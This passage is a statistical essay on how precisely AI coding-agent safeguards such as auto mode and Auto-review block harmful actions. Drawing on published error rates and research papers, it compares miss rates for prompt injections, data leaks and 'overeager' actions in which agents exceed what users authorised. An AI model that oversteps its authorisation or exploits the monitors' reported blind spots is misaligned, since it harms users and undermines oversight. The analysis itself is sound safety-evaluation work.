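A judge known to be right on 95% of blocked actions would give the company most of the information it wants. But the company can measure the judge's accuracy only on allowed actions, 99.9% of which are harmless. A useless judge that called every action harmless would be right on 99.9% of them. It would also call every blocked action harmless, so j would be 0 and the formula would put block precision at exactly 0.1%. That figure would look exact, but it would be the same however many of the blocked actions were harmful.

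A skilled judge can also mislead if it is less accurate on blocked actions than on allowed ones. Suppose it is right on 99.9% of obviously harmless actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. If 97,000 of the allowed actions are obviously harmless and 2,000 are ambiguous, its overall agreement on them is 99.3%. If it labels 60% of blocked actions harmful, a company that applied the 99.3% figure to those actions would report a block precision between 59.3% and 60.7%. But if all the blocked actions are ambiguous, agreement on them is 70%, and the correct interval is 30% to 90%.

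There is some evidence that judges do worse on borderline cases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compares a model judge with human annotators on 152 items, each labelled by whether a language model under attack held its position, partly gave way or gave way completely. Most disagreements involved the partial category. The human annotators agreed with each other no better than with the judge, scoring about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was a small test on a different task, but if people also disagree about whether an ambiguous blocked action was harmful, there may be no reliable ground truth to compare the judge with.

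The labels on allowed actions can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain errors, a judge's measured accuracy is really its agreement with the annotators. For example, if an allowed action slowly corrupts data and the company's investigators and its judge both miss the corruption, both will label the action harmless.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much of their training data and methods that their errors may be related in any way, so five judges that agree could all be making the same mistake. The paper instead derives its bounds from outside checks on a judge's accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a judge whose error rates it limits. It leaves for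 future work how to carry a judge's measured reliability from one task to another. A company faces much the same problem when it applies agreement measured on allowed actions to blocked ones.

The company could account for some of the difference in difficulty by measuring agreement only on allowed actions that resemble the blocked ones, such as the 2,000 just below the cut-off. But this would not expose the useless judge, which would still be right on 98% of those actions and would now imply a block precision of exactly 2%. Measuring the judge's errors separately on harmful and harmless actions would expose it, because it misses every harmful action. Random human audits of the blocked actions avoid the problem. The guarantees in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) come from such audits, so they hold however accurate the judge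 is.

### Adding the assumptions together

If several assumptions hold at once, block precision must lie in all of their intervals, so the analyst takes the highest floor and the lowest ceiling:

| Assumptions so far | Block precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 91.0% |
| Blocked actions at least as harmful as allowed ones | 0.1% to 100% | 1.0% to 91.0% |
| Also, harm rises with the risk score | 2% to 100% | 16.8% to 91.0% |
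| Also, at most 0.5% of all proposals harmful | 2% to 40.1% | 16.8% to 80.2% |
| Also, judge calls 60% of blocks harmful and is right on 70% | 30% to 40.1% | 75.2% to 80.2% |

If the company randomly assigns proposals to human reviewers of varying strictness, it can use outcomes from the lenient reviewers to narrow the bounds further, as Chen, Li and Mao (2025) show in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*.

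With a more accurate judge, the assumptions in the last row would contradict each other. At 95% agreement, block precision would have to be at least 55%, but the cap on harmful proposals limits it to 40.1%, so at least one assumption must be false. They would be compatible if the judge were right on about 80% of the blocked actions or fewer, or if at least 0.649% of all proposals were harmful. The log is not enough to determine which is the case. Finding the conflict is still useful, because a company that had tried only one of the two assumptions would have reported a narrow interval and had no reason to doubt it.

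## Computing precision from detection and false-alarm rates

A company can also calculate block precision from its safeguard's error rates. If a test has measured how often the safeguard catches harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones (the false-alarm rate), the company needs only one more number, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such error rates for their coding agents. When blocks are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the calculated precision, and measuring that rate requires deciding which real actions were harmless.

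### Bayes' rule

Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and h for the share of all proposals that would be harmful if run. (In the previous section, h was an upper limit on that share.) Correct blocks make up hd of all proposals and false alarms make up (1 − h)f, so block precision is:

q = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a block given harm into the chance of harm given a block. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode, based on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised, so d is 83%. For 100,000 proposals, these rates give:

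| Share of proposals harmful (h) | Harmful proposals | Correct blocks | False alarms | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 415 | 398 | 51% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

Nearly all proposals are harmless in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, while the number of correct blocks rises a hundredfold. As a result, the share of the same classifier's blocks that are correct could be anywhere from 1 in 50 to 2 in 3. Anthropic doesn't report how often proposals in its real traffic are harmful, so readers can't tell from its figures which row applies.

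Bayes' rule is simpler in odds:

odds of harm after a block = odds of harm before × d / f

For auto mode, d / f is about 208. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a block raises the odds from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 5, which is the 17% in the table. (The same error rates imply that the odds of harm are about 1,200 times as high among blocked actions as among allowed ones.)

Medical tests raise the same problem. Manski (2020), in *Bounding the Predictive Values of COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, pointed out that the medical literature regularly reports a test's sensitivity, which is its detection rate, and its specificity, which is one minus its false-alarm rate. But a person who tests positive wants to know the chance that they have been infected. This chance is called the positive predictive value, and it corresponds to block precision. It depends on how common the infection is, which nobody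 knew accurately in 2020.

Manski solved this by putting a range on the prevalence and calculating the predictive value at both ends. These two values bound the predictive value because it always rises with prevalence, as the odds formula shows. Cellex's test had a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 96.0%. With a prevalence between 1.7% and 61.8%, someone who tested positive had a 28.9% to 97.4% chance of being infected. For Autobio's test, which had a lower false-alarm rate, the range was 60.4% to 99.3%.

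The method gives auto mode a precision between 2% and 68% for a company that believes between 0.01% and 1% of its proposals are harmful. If the company can narrow that estimate to between 0.1% and 0.5%, the precision range becomes 17% to 51%.

### The published rates

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex needs permission to act outside the sandbox, a second agent called Auto-review can decide, in place of the user, whether to allow it. These requests include shell commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders (OpenAI, *Auto-review* documentation). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample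 of OpenAI's internal work.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a feature with the same name. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the feature's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but they give no error rates.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on real traffic | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | Not given |
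| Missed overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | Not given |
| Missed attacks or leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories | Not given |
| Share of reviewed actions blocked | Not given | About 1% | About 4% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each company tested on its own cases and traffic. Even within one product, the miss rate depends on what counts as harmful. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Auto-review missed 0.7% of these attacks when they aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added the remaining categories, including deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They explain that the additional misses were mostly attacks the reviewer rated as not serious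 enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Auto-review scored 96.1% on another test, MonitoringBench, but a case counted as a success if Auto-review would have rejected any action in the run, which is easier than catching one particular action.

If Auto-review's false-alarm rate is 0.9% and its detection rate is 90.3%, block precision is 9% when one request in 1,000 is harmful and 50% when one in 100 is. The harm rate must cover the same actions as the false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues also report an approval rate of 99.93% across all actions, most of which stay in the sandbox and need no review. Using the remaining 0.07% as the false-alarm rate with a 1% harm rate for requests to leave the sandbox would give a precision of 93% instead of 50%.

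The same OpenAI post contains a diagram of 10,000 actions, of which 720 go to Auto-review and 7 are denied. In the diagram, Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3. The proportions match the published approval rates almost exactly, but OpenAI labels the diagram illustrative, so it restates those rates and doesn't confirm them.

### Which error rate matters more

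A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since the 6.6% miss rate it reports for the classifier's first stage does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later repeated the result as a detection rate of roughly 83%, which suggests more precision than 52 cases support.

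Uncertainty in the miss rate has little effect on precision. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a miss rate of 30% gives a precision of 15%, and a miss rate of 9% gives 18%. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate has a larger effect, even though that rate comes from a sample almost 200 times as large. A rate of 0.4% means about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, with a confidence interval from 0.29% to 0.54%. Precision is 22% at the lower end of that interval and 13% at the upper end.

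Auto mode checks actions in two stages. The first is a quick filter that errs towards blocking and has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The second is slower and rechecks whatever the first flagged. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the first stage alone would have a precision of about 1%. Adding the second stage raises precision to 17% but lets more harmful actions through.

A change that improves detection can therefore lower precision. Anthropic had the safety lab Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then strengthened the classifier and tested it again. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic does not give a new false-alarm rate. If that rate stayed at 0.4%, precision at a harm rate of 0.1% would rise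 from 18% to 19%. If the stronger classifier blocked 0.5% of harmless actions, precision would drop to 16%.

### Precision from the block rate

A company that knows its own block rate hardly needs the harm rate at all. As a share of all proposals, false alarms are f(1 − h), the blocked part of the harmless proposals. They are also b(1 − q), the mistaken part of the blocks. Setting the two equal gives:

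q = 1 − f(1 − h) / b

The share of blocks that are mistakes equals the false-alarm rate times the share of harmless proposals, divided by the block rate. Precision is one minus that share. In the running example, the block rate b is 1%, and the log puts the share of harmful proposals h between 0.099% and 1.099%, so 1 − h is close to 1 however many of the blocked actions were harmful. If the company's safeguard had auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 400 of its 1,000 blocks would be mistakes, and precision would be about 60%.

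Dividing by b makes small errors in f large when blocks are rare:

| Block rate | Precision if f = 0.3% | Precision if f = 0.4% | Precision if f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 40% | about 20% | about 0% |
| 1% | about 70% | about 60% | about 50% |
| 4% | about 93% | about 90% | about 88% |

At a block rate of 0.5%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate shifts precision by 20 percentage points. At Cursor's block rate of 4%, the same error shifts precision by less than 3 points. This is why the log alone could show that the false-alarm rate was at most about 1% and still leave precision anywhere from 0 to 100%.

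The log in the running example also includes the 99 harmful actions that got through, so the company could calculate precision from the detection rate instead. If those 99 are the 17% of harmful actions that the safeguard misses, the agents proposed about 582 harmful actions and the safeguard blocked 483 of them. That gives a precision of 48%, compared with 60% from the false-alarm rate. The two results are compatible once sampling error is included, since the range is 46% to 71% using the false-alarm rate and 23% to 95% using the detection rate. The detection rate is less reliable here because the test had only 52 cases and because the result depends on how much of the harm the investigators found. If they found only half of it, the same calculation gives a precision of 97%. Both methods also assume that error rates from Anthropic's employees apply to another company's agents.

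We can infer little about precision from a block rate without a false-alarm rate. Cursor's 4% block rate would mean a precision of about 90% if the classifier's false-alarm rate were 0.4%, but about 13% if it were 3.5%. Gomes and McPeak add that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption and that some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but neither figure measures how often the blocks were right.

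About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included a denial. False alarms alone could produce that figure, which Anthropic presents as a sign that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### How the makers decided that traffic was harmless

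Anthropic says its 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. It describes the 10,000 calls only as actual tool calls from employees and doesn't explain how it established that the blocked ones were harmless.

Assuming that all real traffic was harmless would be the easiest method, but the resulting precision couldn't show that a safeguard makes too many mistakes. Under this assumption, every block counts as a false alarm, even one that prevented a disaster. The false-alarm rate then equals the block rate, h is zero, and the formula gives a precision of exactly zero regardless of what the safeguard blocked.

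If Anthropic labeled its traffic this way, 0.4% is a block rate, and the 40 blocks may include some correct ones. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 calls were harmful. At a detection rate of 83%, about 8 of the 40 blocks were correct, so precision was 21% and the false-alarm rate was 0.32%. If 48 of the calls were harmful, all 40 blocks could have been correct. Under this labeling, the published figure is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, and precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

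OpenAI judged Auto-review against its users' decisions. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often it agreed to requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% that it would have refused count as mistakes, even if some were harmful. Among 100,000 approved requests, there would be 900 refusals. If 100 of the approved requests were harmful, a reviewer with a detection rate of 90.3% would catch about 90 of them, and a tenth of the refusals would be correct. If 500 were harmful, about half of the refusals would be correct. OpenAI also monitors how often users override a refusal, but an override is also a decision by a user who wants the work to continue.

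Cursor's developers labelled individual actions from roughly 12 hours of internal sessions. After removing duplicates of common actions, they had 6,122 labelled rows, and they then added synthetic dangerous cases. Labels like these could be used to calculate a real false-alarm rate, but removing duplicates changes what that rate means. A harmless command that agents run a thousand times a day counts the same as one they run once a month. If the classifier handles common commands well, the false-alarm rate will be higher on the trimmed set than on live traffic. To estimate the live rate, the developers would need to weight each row by how often the action occurs.

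They also had to relabel or rebuild the test set each time they changed the categories of behaviour the classifier should recognise. The classifier sometimes allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, which they took as a sign that the policy or the prompt was underspecified.

### What a user's approval is worth

Users now approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, although they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents to them. The company thinks many people approve individual commands by reflex. To find out how much such approvals are worth, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever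 the tester chose. Auto mode judged the same commands. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

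If real users behave like the testers, they approve 86% of harmful requests and 97% of all requests. An approved request is therefore about 0.89 times as likely to be harmful as an unreviewed one, so approval is only slight evidence that an action is harmless. Most approved actions are harmless, but mainly because most actions are. Among the few actions that a safeguard would block, approval is a much less reliable sign of harmlessness. Real users might approve fewer harmful requests than the testers, who were not working on their own projects, because people may take more care when their own files are at risk. They could also approve more, because real dangers are often less obvious than the planted commands.

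Labels based on refusals also miss the dangers that people overlook. Auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved, so the dangers people notice seem to be easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic drew its 52 overeager actions from cases that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. If the dangers everybody overlooked are harder to catch, the true miss rate is above 17%.

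The study measures auto mode's detection rate but doesn't estimate its precision. Every planted command was dangerous, so every block was correct, and a safeguard that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. To estimate precision, the researchers would also have to plant harmless commands, including some that look alarming, and know how often each kind occurs in real work.

### Actions known to be harmless

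Manski discusses a cleaner way to measure a medical test's false-alarm rate, by running the test on stored blood known to be uninfected, such as samples from before the pandemic. Every positive result is then an error, so nobody has to judge individual cases.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built something similar for coding agents. They wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request, command and files, but with harmless tool code. Blocking a twin is therefore always a mistake, whether or not a user would have approved the command.

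Auto mode blocked the command in 4 of the 102 twins, or 3.9%, about ten times Anthropic's published false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model, so the result does not describe the product Anthropic ships. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5% to 9.7%, because there were only four errors. The twins are all requests to run an unfamiliar tool, which are harder to judge than routine commands.

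The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first, records what it changed and undoes the changes if a language model rejects them. It blocked the harmful command in 86 of the 102 dangerous tasks and the harmless command in one of their 102 harmless twins. Its precision was therefore 99% on this benchmark, where half the tasks are dangerous. If one proposed command in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 8%. Because the false-alarm rate is estimated from a single error, it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, which would put precision between 33% and 2% at that harm rate.

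Error rates can also vary widely between kinds of work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests about running and maintaining software. The user's aim was always clear, but the request left open how much the agent could touch or how risky the job was. The classifier reviewed 160 actions, missing 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocking 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Auto mode never sends file edits inside the project to the classifier, and including the 93 such edits in the test raises the miss rate to 81.0%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload.

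The published percentages fit only one set of whole numbers, 91 harmful actions and 69 harmless ones. The classifier therefore blocked 27 harmful actions and 22 harmless ones, a precision of 55%. This is much higher than the 17% calculated from Anthropic's own error rates at a harm rate of 0.1%, even though both error rates are far worse here, because 57% of the reviewed actions were harmful. At a harm rate of 0.1%, these error rates would give a precision of about 0.1%, no better than blocking at random.

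Of the 111 actions that the classifier allowed, 64 (58%) were harmful, so blocked actions were slightly less likely to be harmful than allowed ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but on these ambiguous tasks there is no sign that blocked actions were more likely to be harmful, which most owners of a safeguard would assume.

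## Sensitivity parameters: how far blocked actions may differ from allowed ones

If we assume only that blocked actions are at least as harmful as allowed ones, they could be twice as harmful or a thousand times as harmful. A sensitivity parameter is a number that limits this gap. The analyst picks a value, calculates which levels of block precision it permits, and repeats the calculation with other values. Statisticians developed the method for studies without randomly assigned treatments, to find out how much unrecorded differences between treated and untreated people could distort a result. A large value is undesirable in those studies but mostly desirable for a safeguard, because here the parameter measures how well the safeguard separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

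### Four ways to limit the gap

All the models below compare blocked and allowed actions within a group that shares the same recorded features, for example the same tool acting on the same kind of file. The harm rates p (allowed actions) and q (blocked actions) now refer to one such group. If an analyst uses no features, the whole log is one group.

The simplest model limits the difference, q − p. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst choose a lower and an upper limit for every combination of features. If both limits are zero, blocked actions are as harmful as similar allowed ones. If the limits are as wide as possible, q can again be anything from 0 to 100%. They also consider limits on the ratio, q / p. Researchers in consumer finance have informally done something similar, adjusting the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected ones. If q is at most ten times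 p and p is 0.1%, block precision is at most 1%. But if 20% of the allowed actions in some group did harm, the same limit is 200%, which doesn't constrain q.

Mansouri avoids this problem by limiting the ratio of the odds of harm, where the odds are the number of harmful actions for each harmless one. A harm rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 4, or a harm rate of 71%. The rate stays below 100% however large the multiplier is.

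The other two models limit the decision to block instead of the harm rate. Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two actions with the same recorded features that differ in something unrecorded, and assumes that their odds of being blocked differ by a factor of at most Γ. Suppose a human reviewer sees two requests to delete a branch, with identical records, but knows that one branch is abandoned and a colleague still uses the other. If the reviewer blocks the deletion of the abandoned branch a third of the time (odds of 1 to 2) and Γ is 3, the reviewer blocks the other deletion at most 60% of the time (odds of 3 to 2).

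Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares an action with its whole group. The odds of a decision given the features and an unrecorded factor may differ from the odds given the features alone by a factor of at most Λ (Tan, 2022, *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*). *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) compares Rosenbaum's limit to the diameter of a set and Tan's to its radius. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) points out that two actions that each lie within a factor of Λ of the group can differ from each other by a factor of up to Λ². Conversely, if no two actions differ by more than a factor of Γ, none differs from the group by more than a factor of Γ.

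### From blocking odds to harm rates

Bayes' rule converts a limit on blocking into a limit on hidden outcomes. The conversion is easiest if the unrecorded factor is the outcome itself, that is, whether the action is harmful if run. Tan proves that nothing is lost by this choice in his model, because a limit stated for the outcome holds exactly when the same limit holds for some suitable hidden factor. Within a group of actions with the same features, Bayes' rule gives:

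q / p = odds of blocking a harmful action / odds of blocking any action

(1 − q) / (1 − p) = odds of blocking a harmless action / odds of blocking any action

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 blocked actions in the running example were harmful. The safeguard allowed 99 other harmful actions, so the odds of a block for harmful actions were 500 to 99, or 5.05. For all actions, the odds were 1,000 to 99,000, or 0.0101. The odds for harmful actions were 500 times the overall odds, which is also the ratio of q (50%) to p (0.1%). For harmless actions, the odds of a block were about half the overall odds, which matches the ratio of 1 − q to 1 − p.

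Tan's model requires both ratios to lie between 1/Λ and Λ, so q can be at most the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ. Rambachan and colleagues use only the limit Λp in their translation. Omitting the second limit makes no difference when harm is rare and Λ is moderate, but it can matter otherwise.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the overall odds of a block:

(odds of harm if blocked) / (odds of harm if allowed) = (odds of blocking a harmful action) / (odds of blocking a harmless action)

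Mansouri limits the ratio on the left side, and Rosenbaum limits the ratio on the right when the unrecorded factor is harmfulness. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two models therefore permit the same values of q. This is also true if the reviewer acts on some other unrecorded fact. The blocking rates for harmful and harmless actions are both averages over the possible values of that fact, so the ratio of their odds cannot exceed the ratio for the most extreme pair of values.

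Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, follow Rambachan and colleagues in translating Rosenbaum's limit on the odds into a looser bound, q ≤ Γp, which they warn may not give the tightest possible result. In the running example, with Γ = 999, the looser bound permits a block precision of up to 99.9%, while Rosenbaum's limit permits at most 50%.

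| Model | What it limits | Highest block precision | Limit needed to permit q = 50% in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | q − p is at most D | p + D | 49.9 percentage points |
| Ratio | q / p is at most R | Rp | 500 |
| Odds ratio | odds of harm, blocked against allowed, at most Γ | Γp / (1 − p + Γp) | 999 |
| Rosenbaum | odds of a block, for two actions with equal features, at most Γ apart | Γp / (1 − p + Γp) | 999 |
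| Tan | odds of a block, one action against its group, at most Λ apart | smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ | 500 |

The meaning of a published sensitivity parameter value depends on which model it belongs to. For example, if half the allowed actions in a group did harm, then with a limit of 2, q can reach 100% in the ratio model, 75% in Tan's model and 67% in the odds-ratio model.

### The odds formula

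The rest of this section uses the odds ratio, Γ. If the odds of harm are Γ times as high among blocked actions as among allowed ones, then:

q / (1 − q) = Γ × p / (1 − p)

Multiplying out gives q(1 − p) = Γp(1 − q). Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 − p + Γp) = Γp, and so:

q = Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

If Γ is the actual odds ratio, this is the block precision itself. If Γ is only an upper limit, the formula gives the ceiling. Mansouri lets the odds differ by a factor of Γ in either direction, which puts the floor at p / (p + Γ(1 − p)). An analyst who also believes that blocked actions are at least as harmful as allowed ones can raise the floor to p. For the running example, with p = 0.1% and no features, the formula gives:

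| Odds ratio Γ | Block precision | Harmful actions among 1,000 blocked | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 91 | 47.9% | 0.91% |
| 999 | 50% | 500 | 83.5% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 909 | 90.2% | 0.09% |

As long as harm is also rare among blocked actions, multiplying Γ by ten multiplies precision by almost ten. Later increases in Γ have a smaller effect because precision cannot exceed 100%.

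Precision now depends on p, the harm rate among allowed actions, which did not affect the bounds without assumptions. If investigators found only half of the harm, p is really 0.2%, and a Γ of 999 gives a precision of 67% instead of 50%. Sampling error in p puts precision at Γ = 999 anywhere between 44% and 55%, and ten times as much traffic would narrow that range to between 48% and 51%. A longer log is useful once Γ has been chosen, but it can't help anyone choose Γ. As *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* notes, Rosenbaum's model is compatible with any observed data, so no log can prove a chosen value wrong.

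### A good safeguard has a large Γ

When an analyst uses no features, Γ is a familiar measure of the safeguard's accuracy. Let A be the number of blocked actions that were harmful and C the number that were harmless. The log supplies the 99 harmful and 98,901 harmless actions that the safeguard allowed. The odds of harm among blocked actions, divided by the odds among allowed ones, are:

(A / C) / (99 / 98,901) = (A × 98,901) / (C × 99)

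The odds of blocking a harmful action, divided by the odds of blocking a harmless one, are:

(A / 99) / (C / 98,901) = (A × 98,901) / (C × 99)

These are the same number, whatever A and C are. Medical researchers call it the diagnostic odds ratio of a test. In terms of the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

Γ = [d / (1 − d)] / [f / (1 − f)]

A safeguard with a Γ of 1 blocks harmful and harmless actions equally often, and a good safeguard has a large Γ by design. The Cellex antibody test, whose predictive value Manski bounded, has a diagnostic odds ratio of about 360. Very different safeguards can have the same Γ. A safeguard that catches half of all harmful actions and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones has a Γ of 999, as does the one in the fourth row of the table, which catches 83.5% and blocks 0.5%.

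Values in studies of lending and health care are much smaller. Mansouri illustrates the odds formula with a Γ of 2. In a simulation, Guerdan and colleagues set Tan's Λ to 1.4, and Rambachan and colleagues let the ratio of the two outcome rates vary between 2/3 and 3/2. Such values are reasonable when the features explain most of the decision and the parameter only has to cover information missing from the case file. Without features, the parameter has to cover the whole effect of the safeguard's judgement. In the running example, a Γ of 2 would mean a block precision of 0.2%, or two harmful actions per 1,000 blocks. A safeguard with that Γ that caught half of the harmful actions would also block a third of the harmless ones. An analyst who borrowed a small value from epidemiology to be cautious would therefore be assuming that the safeguard barely distinguishes harmful actions from harmless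 ones.

The error rates Anthropic published for auto mode imply a Γ of about 1,200, with a range of roughly 590 to 2,400 after allowing for sampling error in the misses. With p = 0.1%, as in the running example, precision is about 55%, with a range of 37% to 71%. Sampling error in the false-alarm rate would widen the range further.

These numbers come from different datasets, which is a more serious problem than sampling error. Anthropic measured misses and false alarms on separate sets of actions, and the 0.1% comes from an invented company. Γ equals the diagnostic odds ratio only if all four cells describe the same traffic. Here, the two error rates and the 0.1% imply about 880 blocks per 100,000 proposals, but the company's safeguard blocked 1,000. That mismatch is why 55% falls between the 48% and 60% that the company got by using one error rate at a time. A change of workload can have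 a much larger effect. Auto mode's diagnostic odds ratio was about 0.9 on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used to test it.

### How Stoye bounded infections

*Bounding infection prevalence by bounding selectivity and accuracy of tests* (Stoye, 2022) uses the same kind of odds ratio to estimate how many people had caught COVID-19 in early 2020. Its parameter, κ, is the odds of getting a test for an infected person divided by the odds for an uninfected one. By the argument above, the odds of infection among tested people are κ times the odds among untested people. Because health services tested the riskier group, the analyst divides the observed odds by κ to get the odds among untested people, whereas with a safeguard the analyst multiplies.

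Stoye assumed that κ was at least 1, meaning that infected people were at least as likely to get tested, and set no upper limit. He also assumed that a test detected between 70% and 95% of infections among those tested. In Illinois on 6 April 2020, 19.5% of the people tested had positive results. If the test detected only 70% of infections, 27.9% of tested people were infected. His formula then gives these ceilings for the whole state:

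| Smallest κ that the analyst considers possible | Highest share of Illinois residents infected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% |
| 2 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% |

The floor is 0.1% in every row, because without an upper limit on κ it remains possible that almost no untested person was infected.

Manski and Molinari's ceiling for the same day was 51.7%, because they assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, while Stoye limited the share of infections that the test missed. He objects that their assumption keeps the ceiling at 40% or more even if every test comes back negative. If 10% of tests came back positive, their assumption would also imply that the test detected only 22% to 53% of infections, which he considers far below any plausible figure. The share of negative results that are wrong depends on how common the infection is, so assuming a range for that share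 also assumes something about how common the infection is.

A company that assumes a range for block precision makes the same mistake, since precision depends on how many of the agents' proposals are harmful. It can instead state a range for Γ without assuming a particular harm rate. Stoye adds that an odds ratio fits naturally into a logit model, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, so existing studies can suggest plausible values. For a safeguard, the equivalent would be a logit model of whether it blocks an action, fitted to test cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

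His use of a lower limit also applies to safeguards. An upper limit on Γ only caps how precise the safeguard can be, so it can never show that most blocks were right. To show that precision is above some useful level, a company has to assume a lower limit on Γ. In the running example, block precision is at least 9.1% if Γ is at least 100, and at least 50% if Γ is at least 999. A medical researcher's conclusion usually looks stronger if hidden differences are assumed to be small, but a safeguard looks more precise if they are assumed to be large, so readers should want evidence for the lower limit a company chooses.

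### Confounding or no overlap

Using recorded features can make Γ smaller and easier to defend. Suppose the company separates shell commands from all other actions, and that 91 of the 99 harmful allowed actions were shell commands. If the odds of harm are at most 100 times as high for blocked actions as for allowed ones of the same kind, the ceilings are:

| | Allowed | Harmful among allowed | Blocked | Highest block precision at Γ = 100 |
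|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 9,100 | 91 (1%) | 900 | 50.3% |
| Other actions | 89,900 | 8 (0.009%) | 100 | 0.9% |
| Both, calculated separately and then added | 99,000 | 99 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 45.3% |
| Both, treated as one group | 99,000 | 99 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 9.1% |

For the same Γ, precision can be as high as 45.3% if the analyst separates shell commands from other actions, but only 9.1% if the analyst groups them together. Γ would have to be about 830 to allow 45.3% in a single group. The safeguard blocks 9% of shell commands and 0.1% of other actions, and shell commands do more harm, so much of its ability to pick out harmful actions comes from blocking shell commands more often. Once the analyst accounts for the kind of action, Γ only has to cover the safeguard's ability to pick out harmful actions within each kind. A value of Γ therefore applies only to a specific list of features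 and shouldn't be reused for a longer or shorter one.

If the safeguard is a program and the company logs all of its inputs, including every input among the features would leave no hidden confounder. Whether a colleague still needs a branch affects how much harm deleting it does, but a classifier with no information about the colleague can't use that fact, so it isn't a confounder. Among actions with identical inputs, blocked and allowed ones would be equally harmful on average, and Γ would be 1.

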